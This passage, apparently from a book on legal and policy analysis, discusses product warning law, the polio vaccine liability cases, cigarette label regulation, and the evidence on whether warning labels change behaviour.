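Rheingold and Feinglass also use an example from food labels, the warning that a product contains phenylalanine, which can damage the brains of the few people with phenylketonuria. They ask who else resents having to read it, and probably almost nobody does. But that warning is unusually easy to skip, because it can open with the name of the people it is for. A line about valves or blade guards concerns every user, so each of them has to read it to find out whether it says anything new. Layout can help only so much, since large red type makes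 one hazard stand out only if the others are in smaller type.

Twerski and Henderson's later remedy, the "reasonable alternative warning", is more practical. Plaintiffs would have to specify the exact warning they say was needed, as most courts already require for a safer design, and show how it would have reduced or prevented the harm. Twerski and Henderson left this requirement out when they drafted the *Restatement*, partly because it seemed awkward to ask for an "alternative" when many products carry no warning at all, and partly because they underestimated what was at stake. The proposal would not measure dilution, but it would at least let jurors compare two complete labels and see how much longer one takes to read.

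### The heeding presumption

Even if a warning was owed, the injured person has to show that it would have prevented the injury. Twerski and Cohen (2010), in *Resolving the Dilemma of Nonjusticiable Causation in Failure-to-Warn Litigation*, conclude from the social science that proving this is impossible in all but extreme cases. Nobody can observe what Cotton would have done with a better label, and he had good reason to say he would have followed it.

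Many courts deal with this through the heeding presumption. They assume the injured person would have followed an adequate warning unless the seller shows otherwise. New Jersey adopted the presumption in 1993, when its highest court ruled for George Coffman, an asbestos worker who had sued Keene Corporation. Keene had argued that Coffman had no evidence he would have followed a warning, according to Appellate Law NJ's *The Anniversary of New Jersey's Adoption of the "Heeding Presumption"*. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Theer v. Philip Carey* (1993) summarizes the rule as presuming that a company helped cause the injury if it cannot show that the plaintiff would have disregarded a warning.

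Courts can adopt this rule without believing that people read labels. Geistfeld points out that the New Jersey court based it on public policy. One purpose is to spare juries from deciding cases on speculative, self-serving testimony. Geistfeld adds an argument about incentives, which is strongest for risks that users can avoid only by not buying the product. Suppose disclosing a risk would make a product seem $1 more expensive to buyers. If courts made the seller pay for only half of the $1 in expected injuries, silence would cost the seller 50 cents, so the seller would not disclose the risk.

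The incentive argument is weaker for directions like the ones in *Cotton*. If a 50-cent precaution removes the same danger, disclosure makes the product seem only 50 cents more expensive, and a seller that has to pay for half of the injuries does not profit from staying silent.

A seller can rebut the presumption with evidence about the particular person. Williams doubted that Virginia had such a presumption, but thought that Cotton's leaving the valves open, despite what he knew and what his employer had told him, would have rebutted it anyway. In a cold-remedy case that Rheingold handled, the manufacturer's labelling expert testified that the plaintiff would have ignored a warning about taking the remedy with another drug because he was an alcoholic and a lapsed Mormon. The expert's better reason was that the man had already ignored a doctor's advice about mixing drugs.

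The presumption fits badly with evidence that many people ignore labels. Suppose the seller of the bottles leaves off the original warning and one injury follows, costing $1 million. If one person in ten would have heeded the warning, leaving it off caused $100,000 of expected harm. A court that requires proof that this plaintiff would more likely than not have heeded it will usually award nothing, while a court that applies the presumption will usually award the full $1 million. Twerski and Cohen object to both results and propose proportional recovery, based on how badly the seller behaved and how likely a warning was to have prevented the injury. If only the likelihood counted, the award would be $100,000.

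Overpayment also affects what sellers print. For the one-in-a-hundred-million hazard, the expected harm from the whole batch is $10,000. If a court is likely to call the missing line a defect and then presume that everyone would have heeded it, the seller faces $10,000 in expected damages, which it can avoid by spending $1,000 on printing. Unless the line puts off many buyers, the seller will print it, even though it costs readers $28,000 in time and prevents only $1,000 of harm. The presumption is therefore much safer if the court counts readers' time as well as printing costs when it decides whether the warning was owed, as Geistfeld proposes.

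### When telling the employer is enough

Williams had a further reason for clearing Buckeye. Under the older *Restatement* that Virginia followed, a supplier can meet its duty to warn by informing someone it can reasonably rely on to tell the users. An employer is usually a good choice because it has a duty to provide a safe workplace, unlike a shop that would lose sales by passing on the warning.

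Buckeye knew that Miller & Long had a safety department and a good record, and its representatives had visited several of the company's sites and seen cylinders stored properly outdoors. Besides posting a pamphlet, Buckeye had offered to train the workers, but Miller & Long declined, saying it had its own safety director and training programme.

An employer can also reduce how much workers have to read. One safety manager can study a long pamphlet and turn it into a few instructions for supervisors to enforce. At Tysons Corner this worked on weekdays, but at weekends Miller & Long stored used cylinders indoors, against the pamphlet's instructions. A state safety inspector testified that storing them outdoors with closed valves would have greatly reduced or eliminated the chance of a fire. Williams found no evidence that Buckeye knew of the weekend practice, and the legal test was only whether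 its reliance on Miller & Long had been reasonable.

New Jersey has limited this defence. In *Thomasenia L. Fowler v. Akzo Nobel Chemicals, Inc* (Albin, 2022), the court held that a supplier that gives an employer adequate information to pass on must still put an adequate warning on the asbestos product itself (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Case Updates*, 2022). The Chamber had argued that looking only at the label ignores how industrial workplaces operate, and that workplaces are safer when juries can consider everything a manufacturer did to communicate the risk.

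The two decisions are easier to reconcile than they look. Williams thought that Buckeye's label already conveyed the essential danger, so Miller & Long had only the details to pass on. An employer might also prefer not to mention the dangers of asbestos, because a worker who learns what it does to the lungs may refuse the job, while one who learns to close a valve does the same job more safely.

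## The polio vaccine suits and warnings owed for the sake of choice

Clarence Borel worked with asbestos insulation for 33 years, mostly in Texas. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his coworkers believed that it dissolved when it reached their lungs. Asbestosis forced him to stop working in 1969, surgeons removed a cancerous lung the next year, and he died before his case came to trial. He said in a deposition that he "would have gotten out of it" if he had known how dangerous the dust was.

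Wisdom (1973) upheld the verdict against the manufacturers in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation*. He accepted that asbestos insulation might be useful enough to sell despite the danger, but held that the manufacturers still owed a warning, because a worker "has a right to decide whether to expose himself to the risk". Borel might not have left the trade even if he had been warned. In 1964 a doctor who had seen cloudy X-rays of his lungs told him to avoid asbestos dust as much as he could, and he stayed for five more years. But by Wisdom's reasoning, manufacturers owe a warning whenever a reasonable person would want to know about a risk before deciding whether to take it, whatever that person then decides.

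Judge Wisdom took this principle from a suit over a polio vaccine. The risk was about one in a million, and most people had good reason to take the vaccine anyway.

### A clinic without a doctor

The Sabin oral polio vaccine contains live but weakened virus. Very rarely, the virus regains its strength and causes the disease, and no manufacturer could remove that risk. In September 1962 the U.S. Surgeon General put the risk at less than one case per million doses for Type III, the vaccine against one of the three types of polio virus. Nearly all the cases were in adults, so the Surgeon General's advisers wanted mass campaigns to give Type III only to children. By December the advice had softened to say that adults could have the vaccine if they fully recognised the small risk, and that it was especially suitable for parents of young children.

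Glynn Davis, a 39-year-old father of two, took the Type III vaccine in March 1963 at a clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. The town had no doctor, so a pharmacist gave it out. A salesman from the manufacturer, Wyeth Laboratories, had helped organise the campaign and arranged for posters urging people to "KO Polio". Wyeth had printed the Surgeon General's findings on a leaflet packed with each 100-dose bottle, but neither the pharmacist nor Davis read it. Davis paid his 25 cents believing taking part was his civic duty. Within a month he had symptoms of polio, and he never recovered the use of his legs.

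For most prescription drugs, the leaflet would have been enough, because the learned-intermediary rule requires a manufacturer to warn only the doctor, who knows the patient and weighs the risk on the patient's behalf. In West Yellowstone nobody weighed the risk for individual patients, so Merrill (1968), in *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories*, held that Wyeth had to make sure a warning reached the people taking the vaccine. Hamlin dissented because Wyeth had passed the Surgeon General's report to the local medical society, which had decided to go ahead.

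Wyeth also argued that a risk below one in a million was too small to mention. Merrill refused to decide the question by statistics alone. He held that a manufacturer must warn when the severity and probability of the harm, weighed against the product's purpose, call for a "true choice judgment". This test requires a warning in fewer cases than the reasoning in *Moran* does, because few of a cologne bottle's hazards would make a buyer reconsider owning one.

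The second suit arose from a vaccination in Mission, Texas, in May 1970. A nurse gave eight-month-old Anita Reyes two drops of the vaccine. The nurse had read Wyeth's warning, but nurses at that clinic did not pass such warnings on. Anita's mother, whose main language was Spanish, signed a form that released the state from liability and mentioned no danger. About two weeks later Anita fell ill with polio, which paralysed her from the waist down. Wyeth's experts thought she had probably caught a natural strain circulating in the county, but the jury blamed the vaccine and awarded $200,000.

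Wyeth only supplied the vaccine used in Mission, through the state health department. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories*, Wisdom (1974) held that this did not excuse the company, because it had every reason to know how public clinics worked. Anita's parents should have had either a warning they could understand or a doctor's individual judgment that she needed the vaccine. The Supreme Court of the United States declined to hear the company's appeal in *Wyeth Laboratories v. Reyes* (1974).

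### Working the sum both ways

The argument from low cost does not support the warning in *Reyes*, although Merrill remarked that posters or spoken warnings would not have been an unreasonable burden. If one case costs $200,000, a risk of one in a million amounts to 20 cents per dose. If one parent in ten responded to the warning by refusing the vaccine, it would prevent 2 cents' worth of harm per dose. A nurse earning $3 an hour who spends a minute explaining the risk costs 5 cents. The wage, the minute and the one in ten are invented, but with figures like these the warning costs more than the harm it prevents, even without counting the children who catch polio because their parents refused.

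Those children matter more than the nurse's time. Somebody who refuses a vaccine avoids its risk but accepts a risk from the disease, so a warning may do more harm if it leads more people to refuse. The table compares the two risks for every million people who refuse, using the Surgeon General's 1962 figures.

| Who refuses, and the disease risk they face | Vaccine cases avoided | Natural cases expected |
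|---|---|---|
| Adults, one year at the 1962 rate | about 1 | 0.9 |
| Adults, 35 years at the 1962 rate | about 1 | 31.5 |
| Adults, if the rate halves every year | about 1 | 1.8 |
| People under 20, one year at the 1962 rate | close to 0 | 7.6 |

Merrill relied on the first row and concluded that Davis was about as likely to get polio from the vaccine as without it. The economist David Friedman, in *Can Judges be Criminally Negligent?*, points out that this compares a risk people take once with a risk they run every year. Because the vaccine gives lifetime protection, its risk should be compared with the lifetime risk of getting polio without it.

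Friedman is right about the mistake, but it was probably smaller than the second row shows. The 1962 rate was already a record low, and officials expected it to fall much further as children became immune. Davis's dose also protected him against only one of the three types. But the rate includes people who had already had the older Salk vaccine, so an unprotected adult faced a higher risk than the average. The vaccine was clearly worth taking for children in 1962. Davis probably had good reason to accept it too, though if the disease was disappearing fast enough, the margin was tiny and a sensible person could have gone either way.

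The table leaves out the vaccine's effect on other people. Children were the main spreaders of polio, so vaccinating them also protected their neighbours. The United States had 57,879 cases in 1952 and 33 in 1970. By then, a family in a town without an outbreak ran very little risk by refusing the vaccine, as long as most other families accepted it.

In *Reyes*, the American Academy of Pediatrics and a conference of state epidemiologists argued that warnings would frighten and confuse people, and that none was needed once experts had decided that everyone should be vaccinated. Judge Wisdom thought a clear comparison of the two risks need not terrify anyone, but conceded that it would "undoubtedly" deter some people from immunisation. The court still required a warning, because people have a right "to choose and control what risk" they take when no doctor who knows them has made the judgment.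 On this reasoning, a warning can be owed even if it changes behaviour for the worse, or changes no behaviour at all, which Viscusi thinks would make it worthless.

### What the verdict paid for

On this reasoning, Wyeth wronged Anita's parents by denying them a choice. But the jury awarded damages for her polio, and the company's silence caused that harm only if the parents would have chosen differently. The trial judge saw no need to ask whether they would have, and told Wyeth's lawyers that the company was "liable regardless" if it had failed to give the parents the warning they needed to make a choice.

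Wisdom addressed the question by applying the heeding presumption, but the evidence for it was thin. After the illness, Anita's mother took her back to the clinic twice for more doses, although nobody had yet told the mother about the risk. The alternative Wisdom had in mind was the Salk vaccine, an injection of killed virus. The National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985) cites critics who found that no company made it in the United States between 1968 and 1975, though small amounts came from abroad. They added that doctors preferred the live vaccine during an outbreak because it protected people quickly. In a similar case from an epidemic, Oklahoma's highest court made the injured man prove that he would have refused the vaccine if warned.

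Wisdom also suggested that manufacturers should pay for these rare but predictable injuries and recover the money through their prices. This is a good argument for compensation but not for warnings, because a family that heard the warning and still chose the vaccine would get nothing. The National Research Council thought a sceptical reader might conclude that manufacturers would have to pay for every injury a vaccine caused, whatever they did.

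### What happened to vaccine warnings

Manufacturers and their insurers were alarmed. When the federal government planned in 1976 to vaccinate almost the whole population against swine flu, the manufacturers would not go ahead without legal protection. Congress agreed to have people sue the United States instead of the manufacturers, and it required a consent form. The form mentioned possible severe or fatal reactions. More than 45 million people still had the injection, though that figure does not show how many others the form put off.

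The flu never returned, but roughly one vaccine recipient in 100,000 developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. Joseph Califano, the health secretary, decided to compensate them without proof of negligence, partly because the form had not warned of the syndrome. But nobody had had reason to expect it, as the National Research Council pointed out. By the end of 1983 the government had paid over $73 million, less than $2 for each person vaccinated.

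In the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, Congress set up a permanent no-fault compensation scheme, financed by a tax on each dose, and barred suits based only on a manufacturer's failure to warn patients directly. Doctors and nurses instead had to hand out a federal information sheet before giving a covered vaccine. This seems a better arrangement than *Reyes*, because families received the information so that they could choose, and could claim compensation whether or not anyone had warned them.

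The United States used the live polio vaccine routinely until 2000, when it switched to injected killed virus. A 1985 article in the policy magazine *Regulation* had forecast that such a switch would raise polio cases from about thirty a year to several thousand. No such rise followed, but natural polio had disappeared from the Americas by 2000, so this was not a fair test of the forecast.

### Scanlon's hazardous waste

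A family that hears the warning, accepts the vaccine and suffers the rare injury seems to have less to complain about than the Reyes family had. In *The Significance of Choice*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1986) examines why, using the example of a town that must dig up and move hazardous waste. The work will release chemicals that can damage the lungs of sensitive people who are outdoors nearby. Officials put up fences, wet the waste down and cover the trucks. They also tell residents to stay indoors, by post, newspaper, radio and sound truck. One man never gets the message and is exposed on his usual walk. A woman gets it but does not take it seriously, and is exposed when she climbs the fence to watch.

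On Scanlon's account, officials owe residents good conditions for avoiding the harm, including the warning, the fences and the covered trucks. The woman who climbed the fence cannot complain because she had all of these. Scanlon rejects the explanation many people would give, which he calls the Forfeiture View, that she gave up her right to complain when she chose to climb. A man who heard the warning, forgot it and was exercising in his yard when the trucks passed cannot complain either, although he never decided to take a risk. The man on his walk was in a worse position, because what happened to him did not depend on any choice of his. Officials may have done enough for him too, but only because reaching him would have cost too much.

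A warning therefore relieves the warner of some responsibility, but only as part of a reasonable set of precautions. People know they sometimes choose badly, and Scanlon thinks they can fairly ask for some protection against their mistakes. If the officials had put up signs and left the trucks uncovered, a resident who had read every sign could still object. Wyeth could not claim to have done enough for Davis, because it could easily have reached him and had helped run a campaign that told him only to take the vaccine.

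Scanlon returned to the example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), in a version where the warning itself makes the woman curious. Voorhoeve (2007) argues in *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility* that this version exposes a gap in the theory. Scanlon values the warning here only because it makes injury less likely, but it made this woman's injury more likely. Scanlon replies that warnings are good for people in general. Voorhoeve answers that officials often know how a population will respond, and that if they can predict that a standard warning will draw one person to the site, they cannot count it as a benefit to that person.

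Voorhoeve would say instead that the woman had a real opportunity to avoid the harm and the walker had none, but that an opportunity is worth less to someone strongly tempted to misuse it. Suppose the town can warn everyone, or cut the emissions but fail to warn one person. If it warns everyone, the curious woman gets permanent lung disease, and if it cuts the emissions, the walker coughs for a week. Voorhoeve would cut the emissions, and that seems right, even though the walker never had a choice and the woman would have had one.

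### People who cannot decline

The person warned must have a real choice. Wisdom relied on the fact that Anita's parents had "reasonable alternatives", so the scarcity of the Salk vaccine badly weakens the decision. Borel could avoid the dust only by giving up his trade, because no respirator of the time kept all of it out.

The live vaccine could spread from a vaccinated child to people nearby, including some who had no say in the vaccination. In *Givens v. Lederle* (1977), the Fifth Circuit upheld a verdict for a mother who had apparently caught polio this way. Her child's doctor had read that the risk was at most one in three million and had not thought it worth mentioning. If warned, the mother could have refused the vaccine on her child's behalf, but a neighbour could have done little except keep away from the child.

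Scanlon's residents cannot stop the trucks. They can only stay indoors, and someone who works outdoors may not be able to do even that. Respect for individual choice therefore gives them only a weak claim to a warning, and the same is true of many people exposed to risks from AI models they do not use. To protect these people, disclosure has to reach someone who can reduce the danger.

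## Cigarette packs and other labels, and when warnings change behaviour

On 1 January 1966, American cigarette packs began to carry the warning "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health" on one side. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, had wanted a much stronger one. After a committee advising the Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking was a serious enough hazard to need action, the commission issued a rule that would have required every pack and advertisement to disclose that smoking is dangerous and may cause death from cancer and other diseases. Congress asked the commission to wait, then passed its own law in 1965. That law required the milder warning on packs and stopped regulators from requiring any other health statement there or, for the next few years, any warning in advertisements.

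Justice Stevens (1992), in *Supreme Court Rules Cigarette Labeling Act Preempts Some State Tort Law Claims*, reports that more than 7,000 publications on smoking and health had appeared by 1962, so a lack of research does not explain the mild wording.

The companies had no such doubts in private. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote a memo about the Surgeon General's coming report. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath* quotes him as writing that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". According to Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo*, the public learned of the memo decades later, after Merrell Williams, who worked for one of the company's law firms, stole a copy. In 1994 the heads of the big tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson's, each told Congress that they believed nicotine was not addictive.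 *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry*, a study of the leaked papers, describes a sophisticated legal and public relations strategy to avoid liability for the diseases that smoking causes.

### How the label became a defence

Rose Cipollone started smoking in 1942. In 1983 she and her husband sued three cigarette makers, partly for failing to warn her, and she died of lung cancer the next year. The companies replied that they had printed the warning Congress required, and that no state court could hold them liable for not printing a better one.

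Lower courts largely accepted this, so the jury could consider the companies' warnings only up to the end of 1965. The jury found that one of the companies, Liggett, had failed to warn her properly in those years, but also that she had "voluntarily and unreasonably encountered a known danger" and was 80 per cent responsible for her own illness, so her estate received nothing. It awarded her husband $400,000 because Liggett had broken promises it made in its advertising.

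When the case reached the Supreme Court, Stevens found that the 1965 law had blocked only rules made by legislatures and agencies, and left people free to sue for damages. A second law, passed in 1969, strengthened the label to call smoking "dangerous" and banned broadcast advertising. It also barred states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition" about smoking and health on the advertising or promotion of properly labelled cigarettes. Stevens, joined on this point by three other justices, reasoned that a duty to pay damages controls a company's conduct as effectively as a regulation does. After 1969, therefore, smokers could not claim that advertisements should have carried more warnings, or that glamorous advertising had cancelled out the warning on the pack. They could still sue over broken promises, fraud and conspiracy, as LexPlug's *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc* summarises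 the result.

In *Moran* and *Cotton*, the question was whether a seller should have said more. For cigarettes, Congress had answered that question in advance by requiring a one-sentence warning. The label cost the companies almost nothing to print, and it let them argue in court that the law required nothing stronger and that smokers had read on every pack that they were taking a risk. Whether a mandated disclosure is worth having therefore depends on what duties it replaces as well as what it costs.

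### Sixty years later

In 2009 Congress tried again with a law that listed nine blunter warnings, among them "Cigarettes are addictive" and "Smoking can kill you", and required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to add colour pictures of the health effects of smoking. The words and pictures together had to fill the top half of the front and back of each pack. As of late 2026, cigarette makers do not have to put these warnings on American packs.

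The FDA's first set of pictures, in 2011, also displayed a phone number for help with quitting. The agency said it wanted fewer Americans to smoke, but a federal appeals court struck the rule down the next year because the agency had not shown that the pictures would directly advance that aim. When the FDA issued a second rule in 2020, it said its purpose was to "promote greater public understanding" of the harm, not to get people to quit. That purpose survived the companies' free-speech challenge.

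The law behind the rule listed nine warnings. The FDA kept two and replaced the other seven with nine of its own, about less familiar harms such as bladder cancer and cataracts, which made eleven. In August 2026 a federal appeals court left the rule on hold because the law told companies to print "one of the following labels" and then listed nine. Willett (2026), in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration*, compared the agency to a diner who orders a side dish that is not on the menu. A court in Georgia had already thrown out the whole rule because the FDA had not let the public see important data, and an appeal is pending. Regulatory Oversight's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Postponement of FDA's Cigarette Graphic Health Warning Rule* (2026) predicts that packs will stay free of pictures for the foreseeable future. They still carry a rotating set of four short text warnings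 from the 1980s, none of which mentions addiction.

These pictures would cost much more than Fabergé's line of print. The FDA put the cost at about $1.6 billion over ten years, or $1.2 billion if it discounted future spending more heavily. Much of the money would go on redesigning packs and on machinery to rotate the eleven warnings evenly. In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, reports these cost figures and complains that the agency never estimated how many lives the pictures would save (Califf 2026). The omission follows from the change of purpose, since the FDA disclaims any effect on smoking and so can hardly estimate how many deaths the pictures would prevent.

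If preventing one early death is worth $10 million, a round figure close to what American agencies use, the pictures would have to prevent 160 deaths over ten years to match the higher cost estimate. That is about one in 190,000 of the country's almost 30 million smokers. Robinson and colleagues would also count the disgust that the pictures cause people who go on smoking. If each smoker would pay a dollar a year to avoid looking at them, that adds $300 million over the ten years and raises the break-even point to 190 deaths. Whether the pictures could prevent that many depends on what smokers do after seeing them.

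### From noticing to acting

A warning can fail in several places before it reaches anybody's behaviour. In the 1990s Michael Wogalter, a psychologist who specialises in warnings, and his colleagues set out the best-known map of these places, the communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP. A source, such as a manufacturer, sends a message through a channel, such as a label. The person at the other end then has to:

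1. notice the warning,
2. keep looking long enough to read it,
3. understand it and remember it,
4. believe it,
5. care enough to take the trouble,
6. do what it asks.

The warnings in the earlier cases failed at different stages. Alison Nowak never read the back of the hair spray can. Joseph Anderson's father read the trampoline manual but remembered only a word and a rule. Stanley Cooley noticed the instruction on the hair remover, understood it, worried about it and used the cream anyway. In Wogalter's model, the later stages also affect the earlier ones, because a person who has decided a product is harmless has little reason to look at its label again.

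The model is a good checklist for working out why a particular warning failed, but it does not predict how many people will get through its stages. The largest attempt to pool the evidence on that for labels in general is *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (Purmehdi, Legoux and colleagues, 2017). It combined 243 measured effects from 66 articles and sorted them into five stages much like Wogalter's. It also separated labels about using a product safely, such as "wear gloves", from labels about cutting down or stopping. The figures are correlations, where 0 means that the label had no effect and 1 means that it fully determined the outcome.

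| Stage | Cut down or stop | Use safely |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | .32 | .35 |
| Comprehension | .37 | .29 |
| Recall | .31 | .32 |
| Judgement | .22 | .21 |
| Behaviour | .18 | .39 |

The figures in the first column are correlations, not shares of people, and the rows mostly come from different studies, so they don't show that 32 per cent of people notice a label and 18 per cent act on it. To see what the correlations mean in numbers of people, imagine 100 people who see a label and 100 who do not, with half of all 200 behaving safely. A correlation of .18 then means that 59 of the people with the label behave safely, compared with 41 of those without it. At .39 the figures are about 70 and 30.

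The same correlation describes a much smaller change if few people in either group do the safe thing. If only ten of the 200 people give something up, a correlation of .18 means that about nine of them had the label and one did not. The label then changed the behaviour of about eight people in a hundred, rather than eighteen. Quitting is rare with addictive products, so even a respectable correlation can leave the great majority of people behaving as before.

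Results also vary widely around these averages. *Two Essays on Customer Protection Initiatives* (Purmehdi, 2016), the dissertation from which the article came, gives a plausible range of −.30 to .88 for any single study of behaviour, so some labels may backfire and others may work very well. The average correlation was .32 in experiments with a comparison group, but only .14 in surveys. "Behaviour" here includes actions such as shaking a bottle or putting on a mask, but also saying that one intends to smoke less or that a label would encourage other people to quit.

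Purmehdi offers three reasons why safe-use labels do better at the last stage. The danger is usually immediate, as when a chemical burns the eyes. Users who wear goggles still get the benefit of the product, whereas heeding the label on a cigarette pack means giving the product up. And an anti-smoking message is a criticism of the smoker, who may respond by defending the habit.

All three are plausible, but the two columns of the table differ in what people were using as well as in what they were told to do. Of the 243 effects, 104 concern cigarettes, 50 concern chemicals and 28 alcohol. This matters for Purmehdi's recommendation to rewrite warnings on sugary drinks as safe-use instructions, with the drinker told to run for 20 minutes to burn off the sugar. Such a label might well be clearer than one about diabetes, but running for 20 minutes is much more trouble than putting on gloves, and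 the pooled results don't show that rewording the request would make people do it.

### What pictures do to smokers

Researchers have studied pictorial cigarette warnings more than almost any other label, because so many countries (140, according to Califf) adopted them while the United States was litigating. A person who smokes a pack a day may see the warning about 7,300 times a year.

Noar, Rohde and colleagues (2020), in *Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings Increase Some Risk Appraisals But Not Risk Beliefs*, pooled 57 experiments that compared pictures with text alone, with almost 43,000 participants in 13 countries. Pictures made people think about the risks far more, with the average person who saw a picture scoring higher than about 90 per cent of those who saw only text. Pictures also caused more fear, disgust and similar feelings, with the average viewer scoring above roughly 73 per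 cent of the text group. But they hardly changed how likely people thought they were to be harmed. On that measure, the average viewer scored above 51 per cent of the text group, where 50 would mean no difference.

Most smokers had already heard that smoking is dangerous, so the pictures did not work by teaching them this. When smokers reach for a cigarette, the pictures seem to make them think about a danger they already accept, and to make the moment unpleasant. This fits the C-HIP list badly, since the pictures appear to affect feelings and perhaps actions without first changing beliefs. It fits the FDA's legal position even less well, because the agency defended its pictures in court as a way to improve public understanding, while the experiments suggest that pictures are better at prompting people to act than at changing what they believe. Perhaps the FDA's warnings about less familiar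 harms, such as bladder cancer, would teach people more than the usual picture of a diseased lung.

The best evidence about actual smoking comes from a 2016 trial. Noel Brewer and colleagues randomly assigned 2,149 American smokers to have either pictorial or text-only warnings on their own packs for four weeks. During the trial, 40 per cent of the picture group tried to quit, compared with 34 per cent of the text group. At the end, 5.7 per cent of the picture group and 3.8 per cent of the text group had not smoked for at least a week. As correlations, these differences are about .06 and .04, well below the pooled figure of .18.

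Those two correlations are lower partly because both groups saw a warning, so the trial measured only the added effect of a better one. The text was on the side of the pack, where American warnings normally go, while the pictures covered half of the front and back, so some of the benefit may have come from size and position. Purmehdi found a correlation of .32 for placing a label more noticeably, though from only nine effects, and almost none (.03) for pictures that attract attention but aren't frightening.

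An extra 1.9 smokers in a hundred is a small change in behaviour, but the stakes are so high that it may be enough to justify the warnings. Among 30 million smokers, it means 570,000 people who have gone a week without a cigarette. If nine in ten of them relapse, and only one in a hundred of the rest avoids an early death by quitting, the warnings still prevent 570 early deaths, three times the 190 needed to outweigh the cost of the packs and the disgust they cause. The relapse rate and the one in a hundred are guesses, but probably pessimistic ones, since Richard Doll's research on British doctors found that smokers died about ten years earlier than non-smokers.

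Studies of whole countries give some evidence of what happens once smokers have got used to the pictures, which a four-week trial cannot show. Noar and colleagues cite an earlier review of 32 observational studies from 20 countries, which found that after governments strengthened their warnings, usually by adding pictures, more smokers tried to quit and fewer people smoked. Governments that introduce pictures often raise tobacco taxes or restrict smoking around the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the fall in smoking the packs caused. The trial and the national figures at least agree on the direction of the effect, and they have different weaknesses.

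### Food, drink and vaping

Several American states have considered health warnings for sugary drinks, and public health bodies elsewhere want them on alcohol. The most careful review of whether they would work is *Impact of health warning labels on selection and consumption of food*, by Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, which follows the strict methods of Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence. It covers 14 randomised trials, three on alcohol and eleven on food or soft drinks. In a pooled analysis of nine of them, with 12,635 participants, people were 26 per cent less likely to choose a product if it carried a warning. If 40 people in a hundred would have picked a fizzy drink without a label, about 30 would pick it with one. Labels with pictures seemed to reduce choices more than text alone, by 35 per cent rather than 21, but the difference could have been chance.

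None of the trials took place in a supermarket, where ten fewer people in a hundred would be an impressive result. Eight were online and six were in laboratories, one of which resembled a convenience store. Participants saw the label once and chose immediately, and the choice was sometimes hypothetical. Only one of the 14 trials measured how much people ate or drank, and it was not among the nine that the researchers pooled. People in a laboratory have little to do except look at what they are shown, so they easily get through the first two stages of Wogalter's list. In a shop, a parent with a crying child may never look at the label.

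E-cigarette warnings raise the same difficulty in a more extreme form. UNC Hussman's *E-cigarette warnings lower vaping interest and raise quit intentions* describes a 2025 analysis by Youjin Jang, Seth Noar and others of 24 studies with 22,549 participants. Text warnings made people see vaping as more harmful and more addictive. Warnings about damage to health generally had larger effects than warnings about addiction, including on people's intention to quit, yet the only warning the FDA requires on vaping products is about addiction. People also throw the packaging away, and Noar points out that those who share a vape at a party might never see the warning, which is why the group now wants to test warnings printed on the device.

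Text-only warnings changed what people believed about vaping, even though picture warnings barely changed what smokers believed about smoking. This is most likely because vaping is newer and people know less about it, so they have more to learn from a warning.

People can also learn the wrong thing from a warning. Vaping is far less toxic than smoking, so a smoker who avoids switching because of a warning may be worse off. Jang and Noar's group found no sign that e-cigarette warnings make people think vaping is worse than smoking. Plain cigarette packs, however, may make vaping seem more harmful. *Exposure to Plain Cigarette Packaging Increases Perceived Harms of E-cigarettes* (2026) reports an experiment in which 453 smokers aged 21 to 34 shopped in a full-size replica of a convenience store. When all the cigarettes were in drab, uniform packs, the shoppers' odds of regarding cigarettes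 as harmful nearly doubled. Their odds of regarding e-cigarettes as harmful rose almost as much, although the e-cigarette packaging was unchanged. The study measured opinions and not whether anybody later switched or quit, but it shows that a disclosure on one product can change how people see another.

### Why people ignore warnings they have read

Effort is probably the best-established reason. In a 1989 experiment by Wogalter and colleagues, volunteers who had to measure and mix chemicals came across an instruction to wear a mask and gloves. Far more of them did so when the equipment was within reach than when they had to fetch it, although the warning and the danger were the same. Purmehdi found only four usable articles on the effort needed to heed a warning, two of them Wogalter's, and the small group of results that includes them has an average correlation of .28.

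Sellers can often reduce the effort of following a warning. Taping a pair of gloves to a bottle of drain opener might do more than any redesign of the label, though it would cost more than a tenth of a cent. Where sellers can remove the danger altogether, as food makers did with trans fat, buyers don't have to make any effort.

Other people also influence whether someone heeds a warning. Purmehdi reports an average correlation of .33 for social influence, such as the presence of another person, though this rests on only five effects and 358 participants. The finding gives some support to Williams's willingness to let Buckeye rely on the cylinder user's employer, since a supervisor on site, unlike a label, can set an example.

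The effect of familiarity is harder to judge. One theory is that repeated exposure wears a warning out. Purmehdi cites a 2009 study by Karine Gallopel-Morvan suggesting that French smokers had stopped reacting to their old text warnings. But Ron Borland argued in 1997 that smokers who see a warning more often think about the danger more often. The pooled correlation for frequency is .12, which slightly favours Borland's view, but the margin of error just includes zero. Both theories may be right, since a warning could become more effective over the first few hundred exposures and less effective over the next few thousand. Purmehdi notes that existing studies cluster at very low and very high numbers of exposures, so they cannot show when the effect reverses. Changing the warnings regularly is a sensible precaution either way, which is why the 2009 law makes companies rotate them.

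Familiarity with a product has a different effect from familiarity with its label. Someone who has used a miter saw for years without an accident has a lot of evidence from their own experience that the saw is safe.

To the user, this kind of experience looks much like a false alarm. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms in the laboratory by telling volunteers to expect an electric shock and then cancelling it. When he threatened them again, they showed fewer physical signs of fear. A consumer label is a weaker threat, but the harm it warns of fails to occur far more often. If the invented household liquid injures one buyer in a million, the other 999,999 could ignore its accurate warning without harm, and they learn from that experience to disregard it.

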